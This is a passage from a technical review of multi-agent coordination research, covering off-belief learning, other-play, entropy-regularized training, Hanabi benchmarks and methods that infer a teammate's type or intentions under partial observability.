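Here τ is a possible history of the task, and oᵢ,ₜ is what agent i observed at step t. The formula weights each history by how well it fits the agent's observations. It has no term for how likely a teammate would have been to choose its actions. Including that term would let agents use their actions as a code.

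The agent then works out the value of each action. It averages over the courses that its belief allows and assumes sensible play afterwards:

Q(a | hᵢ) = E over τ from B(τ | hᵢ) of [ r(s, a) + V(τ′) ]

V(τ′) is the expected reward if everyone follows π₁ from the resulting situation τ′ onwards. Finally, the agent turns values into probabilities:

π₁(a | hᵢ) = exp(Q(a | hᵢ)/λ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q(a′ | hᵢ)/λ)

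The temperature λ controls how strongly the agent favours the best action. When λ is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the best one. If two actions are equally good, it takes each half the time, so it never has to break a tie arbitrarily.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any λ above 0, this procedure has exactly one result. This follows from working backwards. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on a belief already fixed by π₀, so only one set of action probabilities is possible. At the move before that, the later play is settled and the belief is again fixed, so the same reasoning applies, and so on back to the first move. Two firms that start from the same π₀ and λ will therefore arrive at the same policy without needing a list of symmetries, and their agents will score as well together as each would with its own copy.

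They also prove that the new policy is never much worse than the base policy:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max λ/e

where t_max is the largest possible number of moves and e is about 2.718. The loss disappears as λ approaches 0. In that limit, a random π₀ gives an optimal grounded policy, meaning the best that a team can do if nobody draws conclusions from anyone's choice of action.

A single result is guaranteed only in games where players take turns. Designers can convert other games by putting simultaneous moves in order and hiding each move until everyone has acted, but the order may affect the outcome. The conversion also doesn't solve every problem that other-play solves. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, and would choose among the nine with a reward of 1. The first player would expect this and do the same. Their average reward would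 be about 0.11, compared with 0.9 under other-play.

### Why Alice removes the barrier

In the cat-and-dog game, off-belief learning with a random base policy goes as follows:

1. Bob sees a left flash. He treats Alice as if she had picked one of her three actions at random, so a left flash had a probability of ⅓ for a cat and ⅓ for a dog. His P(cat) stays at ½, and either answer is worth 0 on average.
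2. If the barrier is gone, Bob sees the animal. He doesn't need to know why Alice removed the barrier, and he earns 10 by naming what is in front of him.
3. Alice knows that Bob will respond sensibly. A flash is worth 0 to her and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes it.

With λ = 1 she would do this about 98.7% of the time, and with a smaller λ almost always.

The method depends on treating the past and the future differently. An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, trains each level of agent to respond to the level below. A first-level Alice expects Bob to answer at random even when he can see the animal, so she thinks removing the barrier would only reduce the reward by 5. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods on the original game, the first-level cognitive hierarchy agents took the small fixed reward for quitting. At higher levels, they switched directly to incompatible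 codes for the light. The agents from ten off-belief runs earned 5 in every pairing.

### Bringing inference back one level at a time

Ignoring everything a teammate's choices reveal is a heavy restriction, and Hu and colleagues relax it by repeating the procedure. Starting from random play gives the level-1 policy, and using each level's policy as the new π₀ gives the next level. A level-2 agent assumes that its teammates have been acting sensibly and sharing useful facts. If a teammate passes up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the teammate probably knew of a reason not to make it.

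In the cat-and-dog game, moving to higher levels changes nothing. A level-1 Alice almost never uses the lights, and when she does, she is as likely to flash left for a dog as for a cat, so a level-2 Bob learns nothing from a flash. In theory, agents learn to draw inferences only from behaviour that made sense for some other reason at the level below, so a purely arbitrary code cannot develop. If the policy stops changing from one level to the next, the agents have reached an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than t_max λ/e by departing from the policy on its own. In practice, separate training runs in the toy game began to diverge at higher levels because some situations occurred so rarely that the agents learned them badly, and each new level amplified the errors.

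A team can also use grounded play as a first stage before it makes up a code. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) placed two agents in separate rooms of a maze where only certain phone booths worked. The agents first trained with off-belief learning and an added reward for affecting what the other observed, so that they would look for working booths without preferring any message. They then switched to another training method to give the messages meanings.

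### Off-belief learning in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many possible hands to compute exact beliefs during training, so Hu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict a player's own hand as if all earlier moves had followed π₀. They used this network to train a second one that chooses actions. At each move, the program drew a plausible hand from the first network and simulated the player's action and the partner's reply. The second network learned from the simulated result instead of from what happened in the actual game.

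The table shows average scores out of 25 in two-player games. The colour bot signals playable cards mainly by colour, and the rank bot signals them mainly by rank. The clone bot learned to imitate human players from records of their games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour bot | With rank bot | With clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
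| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Two players can score an estimated 20.92 at Hanabi without any conventions, which is surprisingly high. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They played about another 28% knowing only the rank, usually when a card of that rank was playable whatever its colour. Players who never read anything into a partner's choices score about three points lower than the best self-play agents.

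Levels 2 to 4 recover nearly all of that loss, and cross-play improves along with self-play. This supports a more moderate version of the view, in which conventions are harmless as long as every training run would arrive at the same ones. But the higher levels did not improve with every partner. Their score with the colour bot kept rising, while their score with the rank bot fell after level 2. They had probably come to treat colour hints as a sign that a card was playable. (Other-play did well with the rank bot because the rank bot was itself an other-play agent.)

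With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for other-play. The best score with a three-player clone bot was much lower, 14.09 at level 2.

### Rewarding randomness in training

In November 2025, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues outscored these specialised methods in two-player cross-play with a much simpler one, described in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Reinforcement-learning programs commonly include a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps agents exploring. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a | h) log π(a | h), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. They found that making α several times larger than usual was enough to make separately trained agents compatible.

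They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. A very large bonus pulls all runs towards nearly random play, where a left flash has no meaning and no agent has a reason to give it one. The agents still learn which actions are better. In the final policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α). Off-belief learning uses the same form, with α as the temperature, but here the values come from how the team actually behaves. After training, each agent takes its most probable action, which removes the randomness.

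| Hanabi players | Cross-play with α = 0.01 | Cross-play with higher α | Self-play with higher α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The higher α was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Forkel and colleagues also trained their own off-belief agents up to level 6, and these reached 24.30 with two players.

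Scores above 24 are well beyond what fully grounded play achieved, so these agents almost certainly infer a good deal from each other's choices. They use conventions, and all the runs find the same ones. This counts against the strict view that agents should use only grounded signals, at least when the partners were trained by the same method. The scores don't show whether a person could follow the conventions.

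Forkel and colleagues describe tasks where the method fails. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can quit for a reward of 1. If removing the barrier lowers the reward by 3, a high α leads her to remove it. If it lowers the reward by 8, removing it is still the best choice that treats the animals alike, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2. But Alice trains with a Bob who often answers at random, so she learns that losing 8 isn't worth the risk and quits. In Yokai, runs agreed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. The researchers also found a mistake in the proof and published an erratum withdrawing the part about the noisy, step-by-step updates that real programs use. The theorem now covers only an idealised, continuous form of training with separate parameters for every possible history.

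### Tests with human-like partners

Human teammates are a harder test because nobody trained them by an agreed method. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a standard set of stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players learn a published collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They then improved the networks by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departures from human play.

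The second stage was necessary because pure imitators play badly in situations they haven't seen. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games when playing with copies of themselves, while the finished stand-ins did so in 0.1% or less. The stand-ins predicted 63% of human moves in games held back from training, slightly fewer than the clones, and gave hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues keep them on a server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants register in advance, play 1,000 games, and may use only 3,079 released human games for training.

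The first two-player results were as follows:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a human clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Agent trained with a varied population of agents | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
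| *For comparison:* the stand-ins themselves | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 |
| *For comparison:* agent trained to partner a clone | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |

This strongly supports off-belief learning, which came within two points of the stand-ins' own score without training on any human games. Other-play was far less reliable. It usually did reasonably well, with a median score of 19, but its mean was much lower because it lost all its lives in many games and scored 0.

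Still, the agent in the test was level 4, which does interpret its partner's choices. Level 1, which follows the strict view, did noticeably worse with the older clone bot. Off-belief learning's advantage also seems to depend on having little human data. In the last row, an agent that trained with a clone built from all 101,096 games beat off-belief learning by a point and a half, so learning people's conventions helps when there are enough records to learn them from.

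The three-player test did not include off-belief learning, because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had the highest score, 14.62, when given a description of the H-Group conventions. It played only 100 games, and language models have improved greatly since, so its score is a poor guide to what current models could do.

The stand-ins are also not people, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with real players to future work. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had already reported such games for agents built from human data. Two agents did better than human experts when paired with a diverse range of unfamiliar players. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better than the agents when paired with one another. The groups were small, but the pattern makes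 sense because experts share conventions that help them play with other experts and can get in the way with everyone else.

### Symmetries that nobody has listed

Designers using other-play must specify the symmetries before training starts. That is easy in Hanabi, where anyone can see that the colours are interchangeable, and much harder in traffic or a hospital. An incomplete list can do harm. Suppose the designers of the cat-and-dog game notice that the two lights are interchangeable but overlook that the two animals are. Other-play then rules out codes that distinguish the left light from the right, but still allows the 7.5-point plan in which Alice flashes a light only for a cat and Bob answers "cat" to any flash. Training will favour this plan over always removing the barrier, but the mirror-image plan, with a flash only for a dog, scores just as well. When an Alice with one plan meets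 a Bob with the other, they average ½ × (−10) + ½ × 5 = −2.5. Across random pairings the average is 2.5, half of the 5 points they would get by always removing the barrier.

Programs can search for symmetries, but Forkel and colleagues point out that the existing method finds only approximate ones and may miss some. Treutlein and colleagues showed that even with a complete list of symmetries, other-play can have several optimal policies that are incompatible with one another. This objection is serious for other-play but doesn't affect the view as a whole, since off-belief learning and high-entropy training don't need a list of symmetries.

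### What a teammate's choices reveal

The second objection applies to grounded play itself. A teammate usually has a reason for choosing a hint, and an agent that takes the hint literally ignores that reason. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) found a way to detect this lost information in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculate the probability that it fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually fail. They prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the players use only what they have seen in the game, and partners' choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

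In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the literal calculation predicted that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of about 26 percentage points. For off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. By the same calculation, level-5 agents' plays were about three times as risky as level-1 agents' plays (24.1% against 7.8%), yet they failed less than half as often. A gap shows that partners' choices carried extra information, but not how much. It also doesn't measure skill, since people had a larger gap than level-5 agents but a lower average score (18.52 against 24.16).

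The higher levels don't recover everything that people do. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that most of the difference came from one kind of move. In the "finesse", one of the H-Group conventions, a hint about one card is the signal to play another. People sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Going by the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level-5 agents hardly ever made them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built from a fixed base policy may be unable to express such a hint, however many levels it has.

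Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that the finesse is no use to strangers. The players on hanab.live know it because their community wrote it down and taught it, so they had agreed beforehand, even if they had never met. The simpler inference that a hinted card is probably playable is a different matter. Off-belief agents reach it without being taught, and it is worth a lot to them. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing cards on the strength of a colour hint alone, the average score fell by 5.77 points. (The agents had no chance to retrain, so the lasting loss might be smaller.)

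A further difficulty is that human partners look for reasons behind hints whether or not there are any. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games in which 228 people played with one of three programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, choose hints according to what they want the person to do next. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without considering this. People took about the same literal risk with all three, playing cards with a 38% to 41% chance of failure, but 14.4% of their plays failed with Full and 17.6% with Intentional, compared with 34.4% with Outer. Two enthusiasts made over half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the same person had played with more than one program.

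Many of these people probably mistook Outer's hints for recommendations. Level-1 off-belief agents might mislead people less, since they do take the partner's next move into account when choosing hints. But they choose hints for a partner who takes every hint literally, and people generally don't.

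## The view that agents should infer what a teammate knows and will do

An agent that treats all strangers alike misses what it could learn about its current teammate. Suppose Alice always flashes left for a cat and right for a dog, whoever she plays with. If Bob relies only on grounded information, he will ignore the lights and guess, scoring 0 on average however long they play. If he instead tries to infer her code and hears after each round whether he was right, he can work it out after one round. Over 20 rounds he would average 9.5 per round, because his first guess scores 0 on average and the other 19 rounds earn 10 each. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code, because Bob is only learning a habit she already has.

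The best response to a fixed teammate is the policy that scores highest with that teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, uses it as a reference point for judging agents. An agent that knew its teammate's policy could play the best response, but in practice it has to estimate the policy from what it sees. This is harder when the two have different information, because each action is evidence both about what the teammate knows and about how it behaves. A driver who brakes for no visible reason may have seen a pedestrian, or may just be a nervous driver.

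### Inference from a few actions

Suppose an agent knows the recipe for a dish and wants to find out whether its teammate can see it too. If the teammate can't, it may be worth the agent stopping to show them. A teammate who can see the recipe picks the right ingredient 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one who can't. At first, the agent considers it equally likely that its teammate can or can't see the recipe.

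Under Bayes' rule, each right pick multiplies the odds that the teammate sees the recipe by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After three right picks, the odds are 1.8³ ≈ 5.8 to 1, which is a probability of 5.8/6.8, or about 0.85. A wrong pick multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a wrong fourth pick would lower the probability to 0.54.

Now suppose the agent is watching from across the kitchen and reads each pick correctly only 80% of the time. A teammate who sees the recipe will appear to pick correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A teammate who doesn't see it will still appear to do so with probability 0.5. Each pick that looks correct multiplies the odds by only 1.48, and three of them raise the probability that the teammate sees the recipe to 0.76.

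| Right picks in a row | Probability that the teammate sees the recipe, with a clear view | With picks read correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The agent needs to see six picks from across the kitchen to become as confident as it would after seeing four up close. Partial observability therefore slows this kind of inference but does not necessarily prevent it, although a short task may end before the agent has learned enough to act on.

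### A library of known teammates

Early systems applied this reasoning to a fixed list of teammate types. Mirsky and colleagues describe Bayesian updating over such a list as the dominant approach, usually starting with equal probabilities. Most of these systems needed to see the full state of the task and every action their teammates took. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, dropped both requirements with a method called ATPO, short for Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments. It works as follows:

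1. Build a library of K models, m₁ to m_K. Each combines a task with a way in which the teammate might carry it out. The model includes the teammate's behaviour, so the agent can treat the teammate as part of the environment and plan as a single agent who sees part of the state.
2. Solve each of these planning problems in advance. This gives a policy πₖ for each model.
3. During the task, track the probability p(mₖ) that each model is the right one. For each model, also track bₖ(s), the probability of each state if that model is right.
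4. Choose actions by weighting the policies: π(a) = Σₖ p(mₖ) πₖ(a | bₖ).
5. After taking action a and receiving observation o, update the probability of each model:

p′(mₖ) ∝ p(mₖ) × Σ over s, s′ of bₖ(s) Tₖ(s′ | s, a) Oₖ(o | s′, a)

The sum in the last step is the probability of observation o under model mₖ. The agent sees only the effects of its teammate's actions. If an onion disappears from the counter, models in which the teammate collects onions become more probable.

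Step 4 has a weakness because each πₖ is a policy for an agent that already knows mₖ is right. None of these policies includes moves made just to find out which model is right, so an ATPO agent learns about its teammate only as a by-product of doing the task.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO on 70 problems from 11 domains, with 32 trials per domain. The domains included reaching target cells on a grid, surrounding moving prey, clearing an abandoned power plant and cooking soup in Overcooked. They compared ATPO with four other agents. Two knew the right model, but only one of them saw everything, while the other had ATPO's limited view. The third used a random policy from the library at each step, and the fourth acted at random. The table gives average rewards in six of the domains.

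| Domain | What the agent had to identify | Knows everything | Knows the model | ATPO | Random policy from library | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Task | 95.6 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| Pursuit | Task and teammate | 90.2 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 | 20.7 |
| Pursuit | Teammate | 89.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 | −7.7 |
| "Pentagon" map | Task | 91.0 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 | −45.9 |
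| "MIT" map | Task | 84.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | −71.4 |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 39.1 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | −46.8 |

On a scale where random actions score 0% and acting with full knowledge scores 100%, ATPO scored between 84% and 99.7% in every domain. Tasks ran for 50 to 85 steps, and on average the right model became the most probable after about 5 steps and reached a probability of about 90% after 20. As the grid library grew from 2 models to 32, the score fell gradually but stayed above 70%.

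These percentages make the method look better than it is, because random actions are easy to beat. On the MIT map, an agent that drew a policy from the library at random also scored 99.5%. Comparing ATPO with that agent better measures what inference added, and ATPO's lead was large mainly where the task was unknown. In the two domains where only the teammate varied, ATPO was about 5 points ahead in one and slightly behind in the other, with wide variation between trials. The test is good evidence that an agent can work out what its team is trying to do from a limited view, but much weaker evidence that identifying the teammate improves the result.

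An earlier version of the method did identify teammates quickly. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, paired it with six kinds of Overcooked partner, such as a greedy cook who never waits and a helper who only reacts. It identified the right kind in fewer than 10 steps on average, about as quickly as a method that could observe the partner's actions. The methods that identified their partner cooked about as many soups as one that was told the partner's kind from the start. But the kitchen was fully visible in these tests.

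The library also takes a long time to prepare. Solving one problem took under a minute for the power plant and nearly 12 hours for the largest map, which had only 4,831 states.

### Learned descriptions of teammates

A designer who writes the list of types has to anticipate every kind of teammate, but people playing Hanabi or cooking together vary too much to fit into four or five types. In *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with hidden variables that a neural network learns. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes the same shift across the field, from Bayesian updates over separate types to learned encodings of behaviour.

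ODITS, a method by Gu and colleagues, trains two encoders. The first takes the whole state and all the teammates' actions, and compresses them into a few numbers that describe the current "teamwork situation". The second takes only what the agent will have access to in use, which is its current and previous observations, its last action and the last reward. Training pushes the second encoder's output to carry the same information as the first's. After training, the agent discards the first encoder and uses the second to choose its actions. The description can change from step to step, so the agent doesn't have to assume that a teammate sticks to one type.

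Gu and colleagues built 15 teammate policies for each of two games, trained with 8 and tested with the other 7. In the first game, predators that can see two cells in each direction must catch prey, and a catch counts only if at least two of them strike together. In the second, agents put up buildings and keep them from burning down. Their method, ODITS, did better than three methods based on fixed types in all six scenarios, although those methods were designed for agents that see everything. Replacing the inferred description with a fixed random one lowered the scores, so the agents made some use of the inferred one.

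One of the simpler baselines was a single policy trained with all 8 teammates, with no attempt to tell them apart. It beat the methods that used types in the building game but did worse than acting at random in the larger predator games. Gu and colleagues suggest that one agent can finish a building alone but can't catch prey alone, which would explain why knowing the teammate matters less in the building game.

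Wang and colleagues extended learned descriptions to the case where one designer controls several members of a team. They first showed, with a small game, why copying a good solo agent isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 with probability ⅓. With two strangers and one agent of ours, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever our agent does. With one stranger and two copies of our agent, each choosing 1 with probability p, the chance of winning is

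⅓(1 − p)² + ⅔ × 2p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = ⅓ and again comes to 4/9. If one of our agents always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which happens ⅔ of the time. Both of our agents can know the stranger's policy perfectly and still do badly if they haven't divided the roles between themselves.

The POAM method trains all of its agents together in mixed teams. An encoder turns each agent's own history into a vector, and a decoder learns to predict from that vector what the teammates are observing and doing. The teammates' actual observations and actions are needed only during training. The predictions improved during each game as the agent saw more of its teammates. In a predator game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II, POAM scored higher than the same method without the teammate model in three of the five tasks and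 about the same in the other two. It also did clearly better with unseen teammates in three of the five tasks, but those teammates came from the same five training algorithms as the ones it had practised with, with new random seeds.

Wang and colleagues point out that the encoder gives the agent no information that wasn't already in its history. A network with a memory could learn to draw the same inferences without being explicitly trained to make predictions. Agents therefore don't strictly need an explicit teammate model, and the argument for using one is that it makes learning faster and more reliable.

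### Predicting Intention of Partner

Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP) is a more recent method, designed for partners who keep moving out of view. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They test it mainly in a game where two cooks make burritos. Each cook sees only a 7 × 7 window of cells around itself, so a cook who walks to the far side of the kitchen disappears from the other's view.

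Like several recent methods, PIP trains its agent with artificial partners. An encoder compresses the record of a cook's game into 16 numbers, and a decoder turns such numbers back into a cook that can play, so drawing new numbers produces new partners. The limited view causes problems before the agent starts to learn, because an encoder given only one cook's window often misses what the cook was responding to. Cooks with different styles then look similar, and the generated partners become less varied.

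PIP deals with this by training a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher encoder sees every cell that either cook could see. Cells that neither could see stay hidden.
2. The researchers freeze the teacher and train a student encoder that sees only one cook's window. They penalise it for drawing different conclusions from the teacher's, by adding a term to its training loss:

L = L_student + 10 × KL(q_teacher(z) ‖ q_student(z))

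Here z stands for the 16 numbers, q for an encoder's probability distribution over them, and KL for a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. L_student is the loss the student would have on its own.

3. The student's decoder generates the partners with whom the agent trains.

The agent also has a separate network for its beliefs about the partner. The location belief gives the probability that the partner is in each 2 × 2 block of the kitchen, both now and up to 20 steps later. The behaviour belief has one part for the partner's next nine actions and another for its longer-term tendencies. When the agent chooses an action, it uses a summary of these beliefs and a measure of how uncertain it is about the partner's location.

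The belief network learns from logs of where the partner actually was and what it did next. Yang and colleagues use a training target that puts 40% of the weight near the partner's true position and spreads 60% over the blocks the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. Training the network to predict the exact position would make it more confident than its view allows. After training, the agent uses only its own window and its memory, without the logs or the teacher.

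### How well it works

Yang and colleagues tested PIP in four kitchen layouts with 12 unfamiliar partners that had different preferences, such as washing plates or avoiding the grill. The table compares PIP with the best of six other methods in each layout and includes standard errors.

| Layout | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 |
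| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 |

The relative gain was largest in the ring, where cooks circle a central block. A partner who disappears there has few places to go, so its position is easier to predict. In the forced-coordination layout, the 1.4-point difference is well within the error. This exception is awkward because understanding the partner should matter most in the only layout where neither cook can make a burrito alone. All the methods scored poorly there.

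PIP also led in a version of Overcooked with a limited view (402.3 against 349.6) and in a mining game (213.5 against 171.3). The mining game rewards each player separately, so it is less clearly a test of teamwork.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed in the open layout:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither teacher nor beliefs | 163.3 |
| Teacher only | 181.6 |
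| Beliefs only | 183.1 |
| Teacher and behaviour belief | 211.0 |
| Teacher and location belief | 213.2 |
| Full method | 249.0 |

Each half adds about 20 points alone, and together they add 86. The beliefs are probably more useful to an agent that has practised with a wide range of partners. A larger network without these parts scored only 145.8, so size doesn't explain the gain. When the baseline's policy network had to predict the partner's position and actions itself, its score fell to 88.7. That prediction task wasn't identical to PIP's, but the drop suggests that how the beliefs are connected to the policy matters a great deal.

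Yang and colleagues also blanked out the belief summary in a trained agent to see how its actions changed. The change was small while the partner was in view, grew once the partner had left, and shrank again after a long absence, when there was little left to infer. Blanking the summary lowered the score most with the partners who were out of sight most often. This is good evidence that the agent uses its beliefs as intended.

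People did better with PIP too. Sixty-six participants, who also had a limited view, each played one two-minute game with PIP and one with each of two other agents. The order was random, and participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. They averaged 476 points with PIP, compared with 370 and 356 with the others, and 48 of the 66 ranked PIP first. They rated its predictability at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 and 3.1 for the others. The differences were statistically significant. The games were too short to show whether people and agents would keep adapting to each other.

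The tests paired PIP with unfamiliar partners but not in unfamiliar kitchens, because it trained from scratch for each layout. The partners differed in where they stood and what they liked to do, but not in what they had been told, as partners can in OvercookedV2. PIP predicts a partner's position and actions but doesn't explicitly estimate what the partner knows. Yang and colleagues add that the logs it learns from are available in a simulator but may be difficult or costly to obtain in the real world.

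### When the true teammate is missing from the library

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates on the list, even if every one of them is wrong. Suppose the teammate in the earlier example can't see the recipe but always picks tomatoes, and the dish happens to need tomatoes every time. After ten correct picks, the agent will be 99.7% sure that the teammate sees the recipe. More picks like these will make it more confident in this false conclusion, and when the order changes to mushrooms, it will wrongly expect the teammate to pick them.

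The mathematical guarantees depend on avoiding this situation. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives conditions under which an agent's beliefs about types become correct, and assumes for those results that the true types are on the list. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2022 paper has a bound with the same limitation. Let ℓₜ be the expected loss at step t from not knowing the true model m*. For a task of T steps with maximum reward R, and any η above 0,

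Σₜ ℓₜ ≤ (1/η) Σₜ −ln pₜ(m*) + ηTR²/(2(1 − γ)²)

If the agent soon becomes nearly certain of the true model, −ln pₜ(m*) falls towards 0 and, with a suitable η, the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If the true model isn't in the library, pₜ(m*) is 0, so the right-hand side is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the loss.

An agent can learn to describe each teammate with a vector instead of assigning it to one of a few types in a library. A newcomer's vector can then fall between those of the teammates met in training. But *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) predicts that such descriptions will work well with new teammates only if the agent has already met others who behave similarly. As *JaxAHT* notes, researchers still have to supply the training teammates, either by writing them by hand or by generating them with an algorithm. The resulting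 set may not include anyone similar to the newcomer, which is also a problem with a library of types.

Language models offer a different source of prior knowledge. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model reads part of a teammate's history, decides which type the teammate is and plays the best response to that type. This may improve the classification, but the agent still chooses from prepared types. A later section discusses whether language models can keep track of what their teammates perceive.

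An agent could also learn a new model when none on its list fits. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023) tried this in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Their agent plans with logical rules about the task, such as the rule that a player far from the goal cannot shoot. It predicts what others will do with small decision trees, which it can learn from about 10,000 examples instead of the hundreds of thousands that neural methods often need. It keeps comparing each tree's predictions with what the other agents do and uses the tree with the smallest errors. If none fits for several steps, it learns a new one.

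One test of the agent was a game where three guards defend a fort against three attackers. When the other players followed policies the agent had never encountered, the guards won 55% of games, compared with 47% when the agent couldn't revise or switch its models. The difference favors revising and switching models, but with 150 games in each condition, it could be due to chance. In simulated football, the agent's team scored in 30% of four-against-five games, compared with 20% for two methods trained on far more data.

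The agent also had private information. Attackers could hide in a forest that only the agent could see into, and it could warn a guard who was within range of a hidden attacker. Warnings raised the share of games won from 58% to 73% with one simple set of policies and from 8% to 19% with another. They made almost no difference with the four more sophisticated sets, and with one of those the share fell slightly, from 85% to 79%. The agent assumed that a guard who received a warning would shoot, but guards were free to ignore it, so a useful message also depends on a good model of the recipient.

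### Teammates who look alike

Some differences between teammates never show up in what an agent observes. Suppose Bob watches Alice flash her lights a hundred times but never finds out which animal she saw. Under both codes, about half the flashes would be left and half right, so each flash multiplies the odds by 1 and Bob learns nothing about which code she uses. To learn that, he needs to see an animal, or at least hear his score.

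*Global Coherence* (2026) states the general result that an agent must respond in the same way to two situations that produce the same observations, so it can be sure of acting correctly only if some action is right in both. Talking doesn't remove this limit, because agents who only exchange messages with one another can't learn anything beyond what their combined observations contain. It can still help a good deal, since a teammate's observations may distinguish situations that the agent's own can't.

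PIP's teacher has the same limit. It can train the student to notice faint clues in a narrow view, but it can't supply clues that the view doesn't contain. This is also why PIP's agent tracks its uncertainty as well as its best guess.

Defenders of inference can answer that many hidden differences don't matter, because two teammates who look the same may also call for the same response. When a difference does matter, an agent can often act to reveal it, for instance by walking around a corner or leaving an ingredient within reach to see who takes it. Choosing such actions requires a planner that accounts for the value of such information, which ATPO's weighted policies don't provide. If no safe test exists, an action that is acceptable with either teammate may be better than a confident guess. This brings the agent back towards grounded play, at least until it knows more.

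### Beliefs about beliefs

A teammate may also be making inferences. It might fetch a tomato to cook with or to show the agent what the recipe requires, depending on what it thinks the agent knows. To interpret the action fully, the agent needs a belief about what the teammate thinks the agent believes, and this nesting can continue indefinitely.

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi made reasoning about what another agent knows and will do precise with the interactive POMDP. An agent in this model has beliefs about combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent, rather than about the physical state alone. The model of the other agent can include its beliefs, its goals and what it can observe. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the framework for agents whose goals may conflict, but it also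 applies to teams.

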